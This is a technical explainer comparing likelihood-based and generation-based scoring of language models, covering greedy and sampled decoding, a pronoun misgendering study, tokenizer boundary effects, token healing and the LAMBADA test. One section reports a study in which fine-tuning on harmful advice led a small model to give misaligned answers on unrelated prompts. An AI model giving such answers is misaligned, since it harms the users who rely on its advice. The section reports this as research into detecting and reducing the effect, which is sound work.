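greedy answer = the token *t* in *V* with the highest P(*t* | *x*)

likelihood answer = the token *t* in *C* with the highest P(*t* | *x*)

Every candidate in *C* is also in *V*, so if the top token in *V* is in *C*, it must also be the top candidate, and both methods select it. Apart from exact ties and extraction errors, the scores must therefore match when decoding is greedy, each answer is one token, and *C* contains the model's top token.

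Structured generation can guarantee the last condition. If the program blocks every token except A, B, C and D, greedy decoding writes the most probable of the four letters, which is also the letter that label scoring selects.

Without such a block, the model's top token may be missing from the candidate list, as "string" was in the archer example, so the model can pass by likelihood and fail by generation. The reverse cannot happen, because if greedy decoding writes the correct token, that token is more probable than every other token in the vocabulary, including the other candidates.

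Likelihood accuracy therefore can't be lower than generation accuracy when the answers are single tokens, the decoding is greedy and the prompt is the same. *BERT-as-a-Judge* nevertheless found lower scores with likelihood than with generation on its multiple-choice benchmarks. A missing top token cannot explain that result, so the cause must be something else, such as the prompt, the length of the options or the chance to reason before answering.

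Two methods can also give the same score without selecting the same answer. If the model writes "string" and ranks "interview" above "arrow", it fails by both methods, but with different wrong answers. Agreement on passes and failures can therefore be higher than agreement on answers.

### Answers of several tokens

Greedy decoding chooses one token at a time and never goes back, so it can miss the most probable string. Suppose the prompt is "For the holidays they flew to" and the model gives these invented probabilities.

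| First token | Probability | Best next token | Probability after the first | Whole string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.5 | York | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Los | 0.4 | Angeles | 0.9 | 0.36 |

Greedy decoding produces "New" and then "York". But "Los Angeles" is the likelier string, because "Los" has one very probable continuation, while "New" could also be followed by "Orleans", "Jersey" or "Zealand". Scoring whole strings therefore selects "Los Angeles", whether the evaluator sums or averages over tokens. If the expected answer is "New York", the model passes by generation and fails by likelihood, which could not happen with one-token answers.

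A beam search that kept two partial texts would find "Los Angeles" here. If the string found by greedy decoding has a probability above 0.5, it must be the most likely one. This is because the probabilities of two different strings can't add up to more than 1 unless one is the beginning of the other, as with "New York" and "New York City". In that case, the shorter string is always at least as probable.

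Without generating any text, an evaluator can check whether greedy decoding would produce a candidate answer. Biderman and colleagues describe how their software does this during the run that measures the candidate's likelihood. At each position, it checks whether the candidate's token is the most probable one in the vocabulary. "New York" passes at both positions, while "Los Angeles" fails at "Los". The same run can show that a candidate has the higher likelihood and that greedy decoding wouldn't produce it. The check covers only the candidate's own tokens, so it misses any text the model would add after them.

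### Sampled answers

Sampling can separate the scores even when all the candidates are single tokens. Subramonian and colleagues derive how often this happens. Let *p\** be the candidate that likelihood-based scoring selects. The model writes *p\** with probability P(*p\** | *x*), and it writes some candidate from the list with a probability equal to the sum over all the candidates. Among the samples that contain a candidate, the share with *p\** is the first number divided by the second. The rest disagree with the likelihood answer:

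δ = 1 − P(*p\** | *x*) / (sum of P(*p* | *x*) over all candidates *p*)

Suppose the candidates are "he", "she" and "they", with probabilities of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Their total is 0.50, so "he" has a share of 0.60 and δ is 0.40. In 100 samples, the model would write "he" about 30 times, "she" 15 times and "they" 5 times. Of these 50 samples, 20 differ from the likelihood answer, "he". The other 50 begin with some other word, and the formula excludes them. Counting them as disagreements would raise the rate to 0.70.

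A lower temperature brings the scores closer together. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, so the three pronouns have relative weights of 0.09, 0.0225 and 0.0025. The share of "he" rises to about 0.78, and δ falls to 0.22. Greedy decoding reduces δ to 0.

The chance that one score is a pass and the other a failure may be lower than δ. If "he" is the correct pronoun, sampling any other pronoun produces a conflict, so the chance is 0.40. If "she" is correct, the likelihood answer is wrong, and the scores conflict only when the sample contains "she", which happens in 15 of the 50 cases (0.30). A sample with "they" also fails, so the two scores match.

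The formula is exact only when each pronoun is one token, the pronoun comes first in the generated text, and the model samples from its full distribution. Subramonian and colleagues used top-k and top-p sampling and looked for the first pronoun anywhere in 50 generated tokens. The formula explains why their two scores could disagree, but it doesn't predict the rates they measured.

### Text after the blank

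When the blank is in the middle of a text, the two methods use different information. One item in the pronoun study states a person's pronouns and continues, "Aamari was very stoic. ___ rarely showed any emotion." Likelihood-based scoring compares the completed texts, so the ranking depends on both the probability of the pronoun after the earlier text and the probability of the remaining words after that pronoun. The table continues the invented example.

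| Pronoun | Probability at the blank | Probability of the remaining words | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| he | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.0030 |
| she | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.0045 |
| they | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.0010 |

Likelihood-based scoring selects "she", because the remaining words are three times as probable after "she" as after "he". A model that generates from the text before the blank has no access to those words, so greedy decoding produces "he". The scores can therefore differ even when the answer is one token, the decoding is greedy and the model's top token is on the list. With sampling, *p\** is now "she", and δ rises from 0.40 to 0.70.

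### Pronouns scored both ways

Subramonian and colleagues tested whether the two methods agree on how often models misgender people (refer to them with the wrong pronoun). Earlier researchers had used either probabilities or generated text, and often assumed that results from one would hold for the other. The study covers "he", "she", "they" and "xe", a recently coined gender-neutral pronoun. It uses three datasets in which the text always makes the correct pronoun clear. Each MISGENDERED item gives a person's name and pronouns. Each RUFF item refers to a person by occupation and uses the correct pronoun once before the blank. Each TANGO item is an opening that contains the correct pronoun, and the model continues it.

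The researchers converted each dataset to the other format. For MISGENDERED and RUFF, they cut the text just before the blank and let the model continue. In a second version, they filled in the correct pronoun, kept the whole text and had the model continue from the end. For TANGO, they discarded model continuations that had no pronoun and cut the rest so that each contained only one. They then made a version of each continuation with each of the four pronouns, adjusting verbs where necessary because "they" takes a different form, and compared the perplexity of the four versions.

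They tested two models from each of the Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Mixtral families and sampled five continuations per prompt. A program took the first pronoun in each continuation as the model's answer and counted a continuation with no pronoun as correct.

The two methods gave conflicting results on 20.2 percent of the instances, and on 24.2 percent of those with "xe". Much of the raw agreement of about 80 percent could be chance, since two unrelated tests that each pass 90 percent of items will agree on 82 percent of them. The researchers therefore also calculated a correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no association. The table shows the range across models and pronouns, using the text cut before the blank for MISGENDERED and RUFF.

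| Dataset | Original format | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISGENDERED | Fill the blank | −0.045 | 0.177 |
| RUFF | Fill the blank | −0.058 | 0.240 |
| TANGO | Continue the text | 0.398 | 0.756 |

On MISGENDERED, the probability score barely predicts whether the model will generate the right pronoun on the same item. The association is only slightly stronger on RUFF and is moderate on TANGO. Subramonian and colleagues suggest that models are unlikely to write the MISGENDERED and RUFF sentences on their own, so probabilities measured on those sentences are a poor guide to what the models write. The TANGO sentences came from the models, but this also means that the two TANGO scores share the same text, which could raise their correlation.

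Sampling also accounts for some of the conflict. The correlations compare each probability result with a single sampled continuation, and the five continuations of a prompt often vary. They varied most for "xe" on MISGENDERED, and tended to vary less when the model had already seen the correct pronoun in the blank. The study has no greedy decoding condition, so it can't separate the effect of sampling from the effect of the text after the blank.

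Two of the researchers then read 2,400 of the continuations from MISGENDERED and RUFF. They agreed on 96 percent of the pronoun labels in a shared sample of 200. The automatic check fell short of that level of agreement for many models. It sometimes missed a wrong pronoun because a correct one came first, and sometimes reported misgendering when the pronoun referred to someone or something else. One continuation about Reign, who uses "he", moved on to a student called Winter, and the check counted "her" as an error. In another, the first pronoun was "them", which referred to things that people write down.

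The reading also showed that many answers that passed did not use a pronoun correctly. Models often avoided pronouns by repeating the person's name or occupation, which the automatic score counts as success. Llama 70B did this especially with "xe", although it wrote the other pronouns correctly. Some models instead used the wrong gendered noun, writing "Elizabeth is a girl" after a text that gave Elizabeth's pronouns as he/him/his. The researchers note that whether such a word misgenders a real person depends on the context.

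These errors affect the generation score, so the 20.2 percent can't be read as the error rate of the probability score. Some conflicts may come from the rule that selects the first pronoun.

### Emergent misalignment scored both ways

Haseeb and Tahir used both kinds of score on much longer answers. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They trained three versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations.

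The likelihood score measures the model's preference between one aligned and one misaligned response to each prompt. It is the mean log probability per token of the misaligned response minus that of the aligned one. For the generation score, the model writes its own answers at temperature 1, and the DeepSeek judge rates them. The researchers also tested the effect of replacing the output of certain attention heads (components that carry information between positions in the text) with the output of the same heads in the original model.

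| Measurement | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in preference after training, 10 prompts | +0.290 | +0.296 | +0.290 |
| Misaligned answers, 168 prompts | 26.8% | 34.5% | 27.3% |
| Preference, nine test prompts | −0.009 | 0.013 | −0.022 |
| Preference after replacing three heads | −0.066 | −0.107 | −0.122 |
| Misaligned answers, same nine prompts | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Misaligned answers after replacing five heads | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |

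The two scores broadly agree. Training increased the preference for the misaligned responses, and all three models often wrote misaligned answers. A version trained on harmless medical advice wrote none in 112 attempts, though on different prompts. Replacing the heads lowered both scores in every model. On both scores, the effect was smallest for the medical model and largest for the finance model, although the researchers replaced three heads in one test and five in the other.

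The preference score does not measure how often a model will misbehave. On the nine test prompts, the average preference was close to zero, so the models favoured neither response by much, yet 39 to 51 percent of their own answers to the same prompts were misaligned. The preference compares two fixed responses, while a model generating its own answer could write anything. Haseeb and Tahir state that the preference "does not directly estimate generated misalignment". All the fixed responses also came from the medical model, so they may be less typical of what the other two models write.

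The match between averages may not hold for single prompts. On one of the nine prompts, replacing the heads increased all three models' preference for the misaligned response. The paper gives the rate of misaligned answers only for all nine prompts together, so we cannot tell whether the models also wrote more misaligned answers to that prompt.

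## Spaces and token boundaries

The scoring formulas assume a clean division between the prompt and the answer. In "The archer released the arrow", the space before "arrow" could go at the end of the prompt or at the start of the candidate. The text is the same either way, but the model receives different tokens, and its probabilities can change by a factor of a million.

### Why "arrow" and " arrow" are different tokens

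*SuperBPE* (Liu, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) describes byte-pair encoding (BPE), the method most tokenizers use to build their vocabulary. A program splits a large sample of text into single bytes, counts the neighbouring pairs, and merges the most frequent pair into a new token. It repeats both the counting and the merging until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Before merging, the program usually cuts the text at its spaces, and no token can cross a cut.

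Tokenizers conventionally split text before a space, so the space stays with the word that follows. If every word is in the vocabulary, "The archer released the arrow" becomes "The", " archer", " released", " the" and " arrow". The vocabulary has a separate entry, "arrow", for when no space precedes the word, such as at the start of a line. Single letters work the same way. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, "D" is token 35 and " D" is token 423.

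When a prompt ends in "the" with no space after it, the evaluator scores " arrow", with the leading space that the word's token nearly always has in ordinary text. If the prompt ends in a space, the tokenizer makes that space a separate token, and the candidate becomes "arrow". This sequence is rare in the training data because the tokenizer normally joins the space to the word.

### The prompt boundary problem

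*From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect with GPT-2 and the opening of a proverb, "In the kingdom of the blind, the". Greedy decoding correctly completes it with "one-eyed man is king", and the first token, " one", has a probability of 0.98. When a space is added to the end of the prompt, the correct continuation starts with the token "one" instead, whose probability is 5 × 10⁻⁷, about two million times lower. Greedy decoding then produces "ills of the world are seen".

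Vieira and colleagues call this the prompt boundary problem and define it by a test. Let *x* be the prompt, *s* a piece of text such as a space, and *a* and *b* two possible continuations after *s*. Moving *s* into the prompt should leave the relative probability of the continuations unchanged:

P(*s* + *a* | *x*) / P(*s* + *b* | *x*) = P(*a* | *x* + *s*) / P(*b* | *x* + *s*)

Here the plus sign joins two texts. GPT-2 fails the test with *a* = "one" and *b* = "ills", because moving the space reverses their ranking.

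The problem also arises when a prompt stops in the middle of a word. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the small model OLMo 2 1B. After "Hello", the model assigns " world" a probability of 0.03. After "Hello wor", it assigns "ld" a probability of only 0.0005. The extra letters should have made the rest of the word easier to predict. But the tokenizer always encodes " world" as one token, so "ld" never followed the token " wor" in the training text. The model therefore treats " wor" as evidence that the word is not "world".

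A trailing space can break greedy decoding without changing the result of a likelihood comparison. If the space makes "arrow" and "interview" both a million times less probable, "arrow" still ranks higher. In practice, the space doesn't reduce every candidate's probability by the same factor, so likelihood-based scores change too, though usually much less than generation-based ones. Bondielli and colleagues also note that a trailing space caused problems for several base models.

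### When word probabilities add up to more than one

Another problem with attaching the space to the front of a word is that the token " car" does not show where the word ends. The next token may start a new word, or it may be "pet", making the word "carpet". The probability of " car" therefore includes the probability of every longer word whose first token is " car".

*Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound for Calculating Word Probabilities* (Oh and Schuler, 2024) proves that multiplying token probabilities can give a set of word probabilities that sum to more than 1. The proof uses an extreme case in which a model gives " car" a probability of 1 and gives "pet" a probability of 1 after " car". The product is 1 for "car" and 1 × 1 = 1 for "carpet", so the two probabilities sum to 2.

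Their correction counts the space after the word instead of the one before it:

corrected P(*w* | *x*) = P(*w* | *x*) × P(space next | *x*, *w*) / P(space next | *x*)

"Space next" means that the next token begins with a space, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all such tokens. The division removes the leading space, which now belongs to the previous word. In the invented example below, a space is certain to follow the prompt, so the denominator is 1. The model gives " car" a probability of 0.10. After " car", tokens that begin with a space have a total probability of 0.60, "pet" has 0.30 and "avan" has 0.10.

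| Word | Product of token probabilities | Probability that a space follows | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| carpet | 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 |
| caravan | 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.14 | | 0.10 |

The corrected total matches the probability of " car", as it should, since all three words start with that token. The plain product is wrong here because it treats the beginning of a word as the whole word. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024) shows that the plain product is right for tokenizers that mark the ends of words, because they use different tokens for "car" as a complete word and "car" as the start of "carpet".

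The error can change the result of a cloze item. Oh and Schuler compare "I was a matron in France" with "I was a mat in France". GPT-2's tokenizer splits "matron" into " mat" and "ron", so the product of token probabilities for "matron" can never exceed the probability of " mat", even though "mat" makes no sense in the sentence. If these were the two candidates, the plain sum of log probabilities could not select "matron". Greedy decoding could still write " mat" and then "ron", so the model would pass the item by generation and fail it by likelihood. Scoring the whole sentence avoids most of the problem, because " in" is improbable after " mat" when "ron" is the likely next token.

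The score of a word at the end of a sentence can depend on what counts as the end of a word. Oh and Schuler define words by spaces alone, so a full stop counts as part of the word before it. After "The archer released the arrow", a full stop may be much more probable than a space, so a correction that counted only spaces would wrongly lower the score of "arrow". Counting punctuation and the end of the text as word endings would avoid this.

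Oh and Schuler developed the correction for psychological research that uses a word's negative log probability to predict how long people spend reading it. The corrected values predicted reading times less well than the uncorrected ones in two datasets. Oh and Schuler report that *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, which proposes the same correction, found small improvements on the same datasets, and they suggest that different statistical procedures explain the disagreement. The argument for the correction is mathematical, so it doesn't depend on which result is right.

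### The space before an answer letter

In label scoring, the prompt usually ends with "Answer:". The evaluator can add a space after the colon and score "A", "B", "C" and "D", or leave the space out of the prompt and score " A", " B", " C" and " D". Published studies do both, and Lighteval, a widely used evaluation program, is inconsistent across datasets.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) compares the two choices on 15 models with up to 72 billion parameters, using the 14,042 questions of MMLU. It measures accuracy and also calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its success rate. Confidence here is the selected letter's share of the total probability of the option letters. The paper sorts the answers into ten bins by confidence and calculates the expected calibration error (ECE):

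ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

If a model had 80 percent confidence in every answer and was right 70 percent of the time, its ECE would be 10 points. A lower ECE is better. The table shows six of the 15 models.

| Model | Accuracy, space in prompt | Accuracy, space in answer token | ECE, space in prompt | ECE, space in answer token |
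|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31% | 82.60% | 3.91 | 4.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93% | 83.24% | 1.10 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47% | 63.93% | 2.58 | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 60.17% | 60.28% | 1.40 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 57.43% | 57.77% | 20.34 | 20.36 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.25% | 57.95% | 7.40 | 1.74 |

Accuracy was higher for all 15 models when the space was part of the answer token rather than the prompt. The gains ranged from 0.11 points for Mistral 7B to 2.46 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 13 of the 15 were statistically significant. The ECE fell for 12 models and rose for three. Though small, the accuracy gains were enough for Qwen 2.5 72B to replace Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as the top-ranked model.

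The paper repeats the comparison on five other benchmarks. Putting the space in the answer token gave higher accuracy in 74 of the 75 combinations of model and benchmark, and equal accuracy in the other. The largest gain was 11.7 points, from 63.3 to 75.0 percent, for Qwen 2.5 72B on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The paper's text places this gain on HellaSwag, but its full results show that model's accuracy rising only from 76.7 to 78.0 percent there. The largest gain on HellaSwag was 9.6 points, for Gemma 3 4B.

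Using the token that normally follows "Answer:" seems to matter more than matching the letter tokens in the list of options. The prompt lists the options as "A.", "B." and so on at the start of a line, with no space before the letters, so scoring the letters without a space might make it easier for the model to connect an answer with its option. *Mind the Gap* tests this idea on Llama 3.1 8B by adding a space before each letter in the list, so that the letters scored with a space match instead. With this list, scoring the letters with a space gave 63.25 percent accuracy, against 61.89 percent without one. But scoring them with a space did no better than with the original list, where the tokens didn't match and accuracy was 63.93 percent.

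With number labels, accuracy was 62.21 percent in both conditions. Llama's tokenizer always splits a space from the digit after it, so the scored token is "1" either way. With letter labels, moving the space still changed accuracy when the prompt included five worked examples (63.90 against 65.78 percent), and in five other languages. Moving the space changed accuracy by 1.5 to 2.5 points, compared with a variation of about one point across six orders of the options.

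The difference in accuracy shrank when Llama 3.1 8B wrote out its reasoning before the evaluator read the letter probabilities. Accuracy was 69.64 percent with the space in the prompt and 70.11 percent with it in the answer token, and the difference was not significant. After the reasoning, one letter usually has a much higher probability than the others, so a small distortion seldom changes the ranking. Calibration still improved with the space in the answer token, as expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 6.36 to 3.75.

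### Prompts that end inside a token

An English prompt that ends with a complete word and no trailing space usually doesn't cut a token in two. In some other kinds of text, a token can contain the end of one word and the start of the next. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, looked for places where a prompt could end naturally and still split a token.

Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a tokenizer can merge characters across word boundaries. In Qwen3's vocabulary, 是一个 ("is a") is a single token, and a prompt that ends after its 是 ("is") stops inside the token. German joins words into compounds, which the tokenizer may split in the wrong place. "Eigelb" (egg yolk) consists of "Ei" and "gelb", but its tokens are " E", "igel" and "b". In program code, tokenizers often merge punctuation marks, so the "():" at the end of "def main():" may be a single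 token.

Xu and colleagues measured how often such boundaries fall inside a token. They used 1,000 Wikipedia entries each for Chinese and German, and for code they looked at the position after each punctuation mark. The table shows three of the seven tokenizers.

| Tokenizer | Chinese | German | Python code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 24.5% | 37.8% | 68.1% |
| Qwen 3 | 20.0% | 6.5% | 68.1% |
| Gemma | 14.1% | 3.4% | 25.1% |

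They then tested what happens at these positions. The model received a sentence or a piece of code, an instruction to repeat it, and the beginning of the repetition, so only one continuation was correct. In one version, the beginning ended at a word boundary inside a token. In the other, it ended at the preceding token boundary. The table gives the accuracy of greedy decoding. Its last column converts the average difference in log probability into a ratio, assuming natural logarithms.

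| Model and text | Accuracy, prompt ends at a token boundary | Accuracy, prompt ends inside a token | Fall in probability of the correct next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, Chinese | 93.9% | 15.4% | about 1,800 times |
| Qwen3 32B, German | 89.5% | 16.4% | about 740 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B, German | 88.4% | 27.1% | about 65 times |
| Qwen3 32B, code | 88.5% | 5.1% | about 1,900 times |
| Gemma 3 4B, code | 99.6% | 4.0% | about 10 times |

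Xu and colleagues summarize the drop in the correct token's probability as a factor of about a thousand. That fits the Qwen3 results and most of the results for code, but the drop was smaller for several models in German. Even a much smaller drop can make generation fail. For Gemma on code, the correct token became only about ten times less probable on average, but accuracy fell from almost 100 percent to 4 percent.

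Larger models did no better, and often did worse. Xu and colleagues hypothesize that larger models learn the tokenizer's patterns more thoroughly, so they assign lower probability to sequences the tokenizer never produces. They do not test this separately.

The accuracy figures apply only to prompts chosen because they cut a token, so they don't measure how often ordinary users or benchmarks would meet the problem. The test also counted some harmless differences as errors. The models sometimes added a space or skipped a character, which can break code, but sometimes they used different wording with the same meaning. In a second experiment, which used translation and code completion instead of repetition, accuracy started lower and fell by 31 to 71 points.

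### Moving the space, token healing and byte-level sampling

The simplest remedy is to remove any space from the end of the prompt and put one in front of each candidate, so that " arrow" and " interview" follow "The archer released the". For generation, the evaluator also removes the space from the prompt, and the checking program ignores the one the model writes.

This works only where the space caused the problem. A more general check is to tokenize the prompt alone, then with the candidate, and see whether the prompt's tokens stay the same. If they change, a token crosses the boundary. In likelihood-based scoring, the evaluator already has the complete text, so they can tokenize each text as a whole and compare the total log probabilities. Tokens shared by all the texts add the same amount to each total and don't affect the ranking.

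In generation the evaluator doesn't know what will come next, so the program has to reconsider the end of the prompt. Token healing does this in four steps, as Vieira and colleagues describe:

1. Tokenize the prompt.
2. Remove the last token.
3. Choose the next token only from those that begin with the removed text.
4. Continue generating as usual.

When the proverb ends with a space, the last token is that space. The program removes this token and considers only tokens that begin with a space. The most probable of these is " one", and the model completes the proverb.

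Removing only the last token is not always enough. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Hello, worl" into "Hello", ",", " wor" and "l". Token healing removes the "l" and looks for a next token that begins with "l". The most probable choice is "l" again, which leads to the misspelling "worlwide". To reach " world", token healing would have had to remove " wor" as well.

Dagan, Synnaeve and Rozière (2024), in *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation*, use a version of token healing that steps back as many tokens as necessary. They tested it on code-writing models with three tokenizers, including one called Identity, whose tokens can run across spaces and line breaks. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the Identity model solved 0.1 percent without token healing and 18.8 percent with it. With a Llama tokenizer, which keeps words apart, the result rose only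 from 22.6 to 22.8 percent. On MBPP, a second set of problems, even the Identity model scored about the same without healing (23.4 percent) and with it (23.6 percent). Dagan and colleagues think the difference arises because the HumanEval prompts happen to end in the middle of an Identity token.

Exact methods consider every token sequence the model might have produced whose text begins with the prompt, rather than fixing one tokenization of the prompt. The most direct way is to generate texts from scratch and discard those that don't begin with the prompt, but this would take far too long. Vieira and colleagues instead collect all the token sequences that cover the prompt, where the last token may run past its end. For "Hello, worl", the sequence that ends in " world" has about 98 percent of the total probability.

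For example, suppose the prompt is "The archer released the arr", and only three tokens in the vocabulary begin with " arr". Suppose also that the model gives those tokens the following probabilities after "The archer released the".

| Token | Probability | Next letter after "arr" |
|---|---|---|
| " arrow" | 0.40 | o |
| " arrows" | 0.08 | o |
| " array" | 0.02 | a |

The three probabilities sum to 0.50. The probability that the next letter is "o" is therefore (0.40 + 0.08) / 0.50 = 0.96, and the probability of "a" is 0.02 / 0.50 = 0.04. To generate text, the program draws one of the three tokens in proportion to its probability, and the model continues from there. The token that crosses the end of the prompt then comes from the model's own distribution.

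The number of covering sequences can grow exponentially with the length of the prompt. ByteSampler, a program by Hayase and colleagues, reduces this number by keeping only the sequences that the tokenizer would produce. For BPE tokenizers, it can check this by looking at neighbouring pairs of tokens. The remaining sequences share the same tokens until shortly before the end of the prompt. On random 100-character pieces of text, the method added an average of 0.72 tokens to the 23.5 that the model would process anyway. Scoring every covering sequence would have taken about 2 × 10³⁰ tokens. ByteSampler's result is exact apart from the small probability that the model gives to sequences the tokenizer would never produce.

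Hayase and colleagues compared the two remedies by cutting texts at random positions and asking for the next character. Xu and colleagues applied both to Qwen3 32B in their repetition task.

| Remedy | English, next character (OLMo 2 1B) | Chinese, next character (Qwen3 1.7B) | Chinese, repetition | German, repetition | Code, repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 32.8% | 15.4% | 16.4% | 5.1% |
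| Token healing | 71.6% | 49.2% | 99.1% | 83.2% | 94.1% |
| ByteSampler | 81.6% | 52.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Token healing recovers most of the loss, and ByteSampler scores higher in every column. Removing more tokens is not a reliable substitute. In English, removing two tokens raised next-character accuracy to 76.3 percent, but removing four lowered it to 75.4. Hayase and colleagues believe that the removed text is then often rebuilt from unusual tokens. The English figures overstate the problem for normal prompts, because a random cut usually falls inside a word.

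Token healing produces text, but it doesn't give an easy way to calculate the probability of a particular continuation, which likelihood-based scoring requires. ByteSampler can both generate text and calculate these probabilities. It reduced OLMo 2's average loss on English text from 6.94 to 0.87 bits per character, close to the 0.85 of ordinary token prediction. But it needs the model's full next-token distribution, which commercial services do not return to outside evaluators. Xu and colleagues therefore address their recommendations to the companies that run the models.

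### Why ordinary English and chat prompts are mostly spared

Tokenizers split English text before each space, so a prompt that ends with a complete word and no trailing space almost always ends at a token boundary, whatever word comes next. This is why the common advice is never to end a prompt with a space.

Chat formats add a second protection, because no ordinary token can run across the special tokens between the user's message and the model's reply. Training also used the same separation. The protection ends if the evaluator writes the beginning of the reply. *Mind the Gap* starts the reply with "Answer:" for instruction-tuned models, and the position of the space again affected the results. Accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was 67.28 percent with the space in the prompt and 68.73 percent with it in the answer token.

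New tokenizers could cause this problem in everyday English. Liu and colleagues designed SuperBPE, which first learns ordinary tokens and then allows merges across spaces, so " by the way" can be a single token. A prompt ending in "by the" would then stop partway through that token. SuperBPE also improved results in a comparison of models with 8 billion parameters, raising the average score on 30 tasks from 39.8 to 43.8 percent and using 27 percent less computation to run.

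The SuperBPE model's only statistically significant loss to the ordinary BPE model was on LAMBADA, a last-word prediction test, where it scored 70.6 percent and the BPE model scored 77.0. Token boundaries may be a cause, since the test asks for exactly one word after a fixed text, but Liu and colleagues did not test this. The spacing and punctuation of LAMBADA's text can also change the scores. The SuperBPE model was ahead on LAMBADA for most of its training, and its accuracy dropped from 75.8 percent only at the end.

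## Punctuation and prompt format in the LAMBADA last-word test

LAMBADA, the test on which the SuperBPE model fell behind, measures how well a model predicts the last word of a passage from a novel. The text has two main versions, and evaluators present it either as plain unfinished text or with a blank at the end. For some models, differences in text version, prompt format and answer restrictions have together changed the score by more than 20 points.

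### Choosing the passages

*The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016) introduced a test of whether language models can use information from well before the current sentence. Each item has a context, averaging 4.6 sentences, and a target sentence without its last word. In one passage, the narrator has a breakfast of toast, fruit and cold water under a tree. The target sentence begins "It almost made up for the lack of", and the missing word is "coffee", though many other nouns would fit if the context didn't mention breakfast.

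The passages come from Book Corpus, a collection of unpublished novels, so outside knowledge should help little. Paperno and colleagues set aside half of the 5,325 novels as training text and took the passages from the other half. They then removed passages that looked too easy, which were those where any of four simple language models gave the last word a probability of 0.00175 or more.

People then tested a random sample of the remaining passages in three steps:

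1. One person read the whole passage and guessed the last word.
2. If the guess was right, a second person did the same.
3. If that guess was also right, up to ten more people saw only the target sentence, with three guesses each. The passage entered the dataset only if none of them found the word.

About one passage in 25 was kept, leaving a dataset of 10,022 passages, of which 5,153 form the test set. Guesses had to match the original word exactly, because judging synonyms for so many passages would have cost too much. The first person failed on about 85 percent of the passages, and the second failed on roughly two-fifths of those the first had guessed correctly. Two correct guesses therefore don't guarantee that a third person would find the word, so human accuracy on LAMBADA is probably below 100 percent.

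The selection also favoured certain kinds of words. Names make up 48 percent of the missing words and common nouns 37 percent. In more than 80 percent of the passages, the missing word appears in the context, compared with less than 15 percent before the human tests.

The best language models that Paperno and colleagues tested predicted the last word correctly in 0.1 percent of passages. Picking a random capitalized word from the passage was correct 7.3 percent of the time. On ordinary passages from the same novels, one of the models reached 21.9 percent. The scores were low partly because the first filter had removed passages whose last word similar models could predict.

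### The accuracy rule

Paperno and colleagues chose accuracy as the main measure. They reasoned that people can name the exact word, so a good model should too, and that giving the word a high probability is not enough. LAMBADA has no list of candidates, so the evaluator can't simply compare the right word with a wrong one. The usual rule instead asks whether every token of the missing word is the model's top choice. Let *x* be the passage up to the missing word, *y₁* to *yₘ* the tokens of that word, and *V* the vocabulary. The model passes if, for every *i* from 1 to *m*:

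*yᵢ* = the token *t* in *V* with the highest P(*t* | *x*, *y₁*, …, *yᵢ₋₁*)

This is the check described earlier for "New York", and current evaluation tools provide it alongside the log probability. IBM's *genai.extensions.lm_eval.model module* documents a connection to the widely used LM Evaluation Harness. For each prompt and target, it lists the target's log probability and a true-or-false value called is_greedy, which is true only if greedy decoding would produce the target. NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities* describes this use of log probabilities as a common way to measure accuracy.

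The rule checks whether greedy decoding would produce the correct word, although the model generates no text. If *y₁* is the most probable token after the passage, greedy decoding would write *y₁*. The text before the second position would then be the same as in the scored text, so the same reasoning applies to *y₂* and every later token. The calculation is likelihood-based, but each token of the correct word has to be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary.

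The check ignores any text after the target, so when the target is "sign", a model passes even if it would go on to write "signature" or continue the sentence after "sign".

The evaluation script *eval llada* includes the same check. The script is for LLaDA 8B, a 2025 model that generates text by filling in masked tokens. It has a separate function for tests such as LAMBADA, and according to a warning in its comments, the check differs from conditional generation, in which the model writes an answer.

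### Why the plain passage is ambiguous

The people who guessed LAMBADA words knew that exactly one word was missing, but a model that receives only the unfinished passage isn't told this. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper, that the model therefore gives some probability to other valid continuations. After "the lack of", for example, the passage could continue with "a proper kitchen" or "hot food".

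The table gives invented probabilities for the next word of the breakfast sentence, and for the sentence ending straight after that word.

| Next word | Probability | Probability that the sentence then ends | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| hot | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| coffee | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.144 |
| sleep | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.035 |
| all other words together | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.081 |

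Greedy decoding writes "a", so the model fails. But if only one word is left, the relevant probability is that of the word *w* given that the sentence ends after it:

P(*w* | *x*, one word left) = P(*w* | *x*) × P(end | *x*, *w*) / (sum of the same product over all words)

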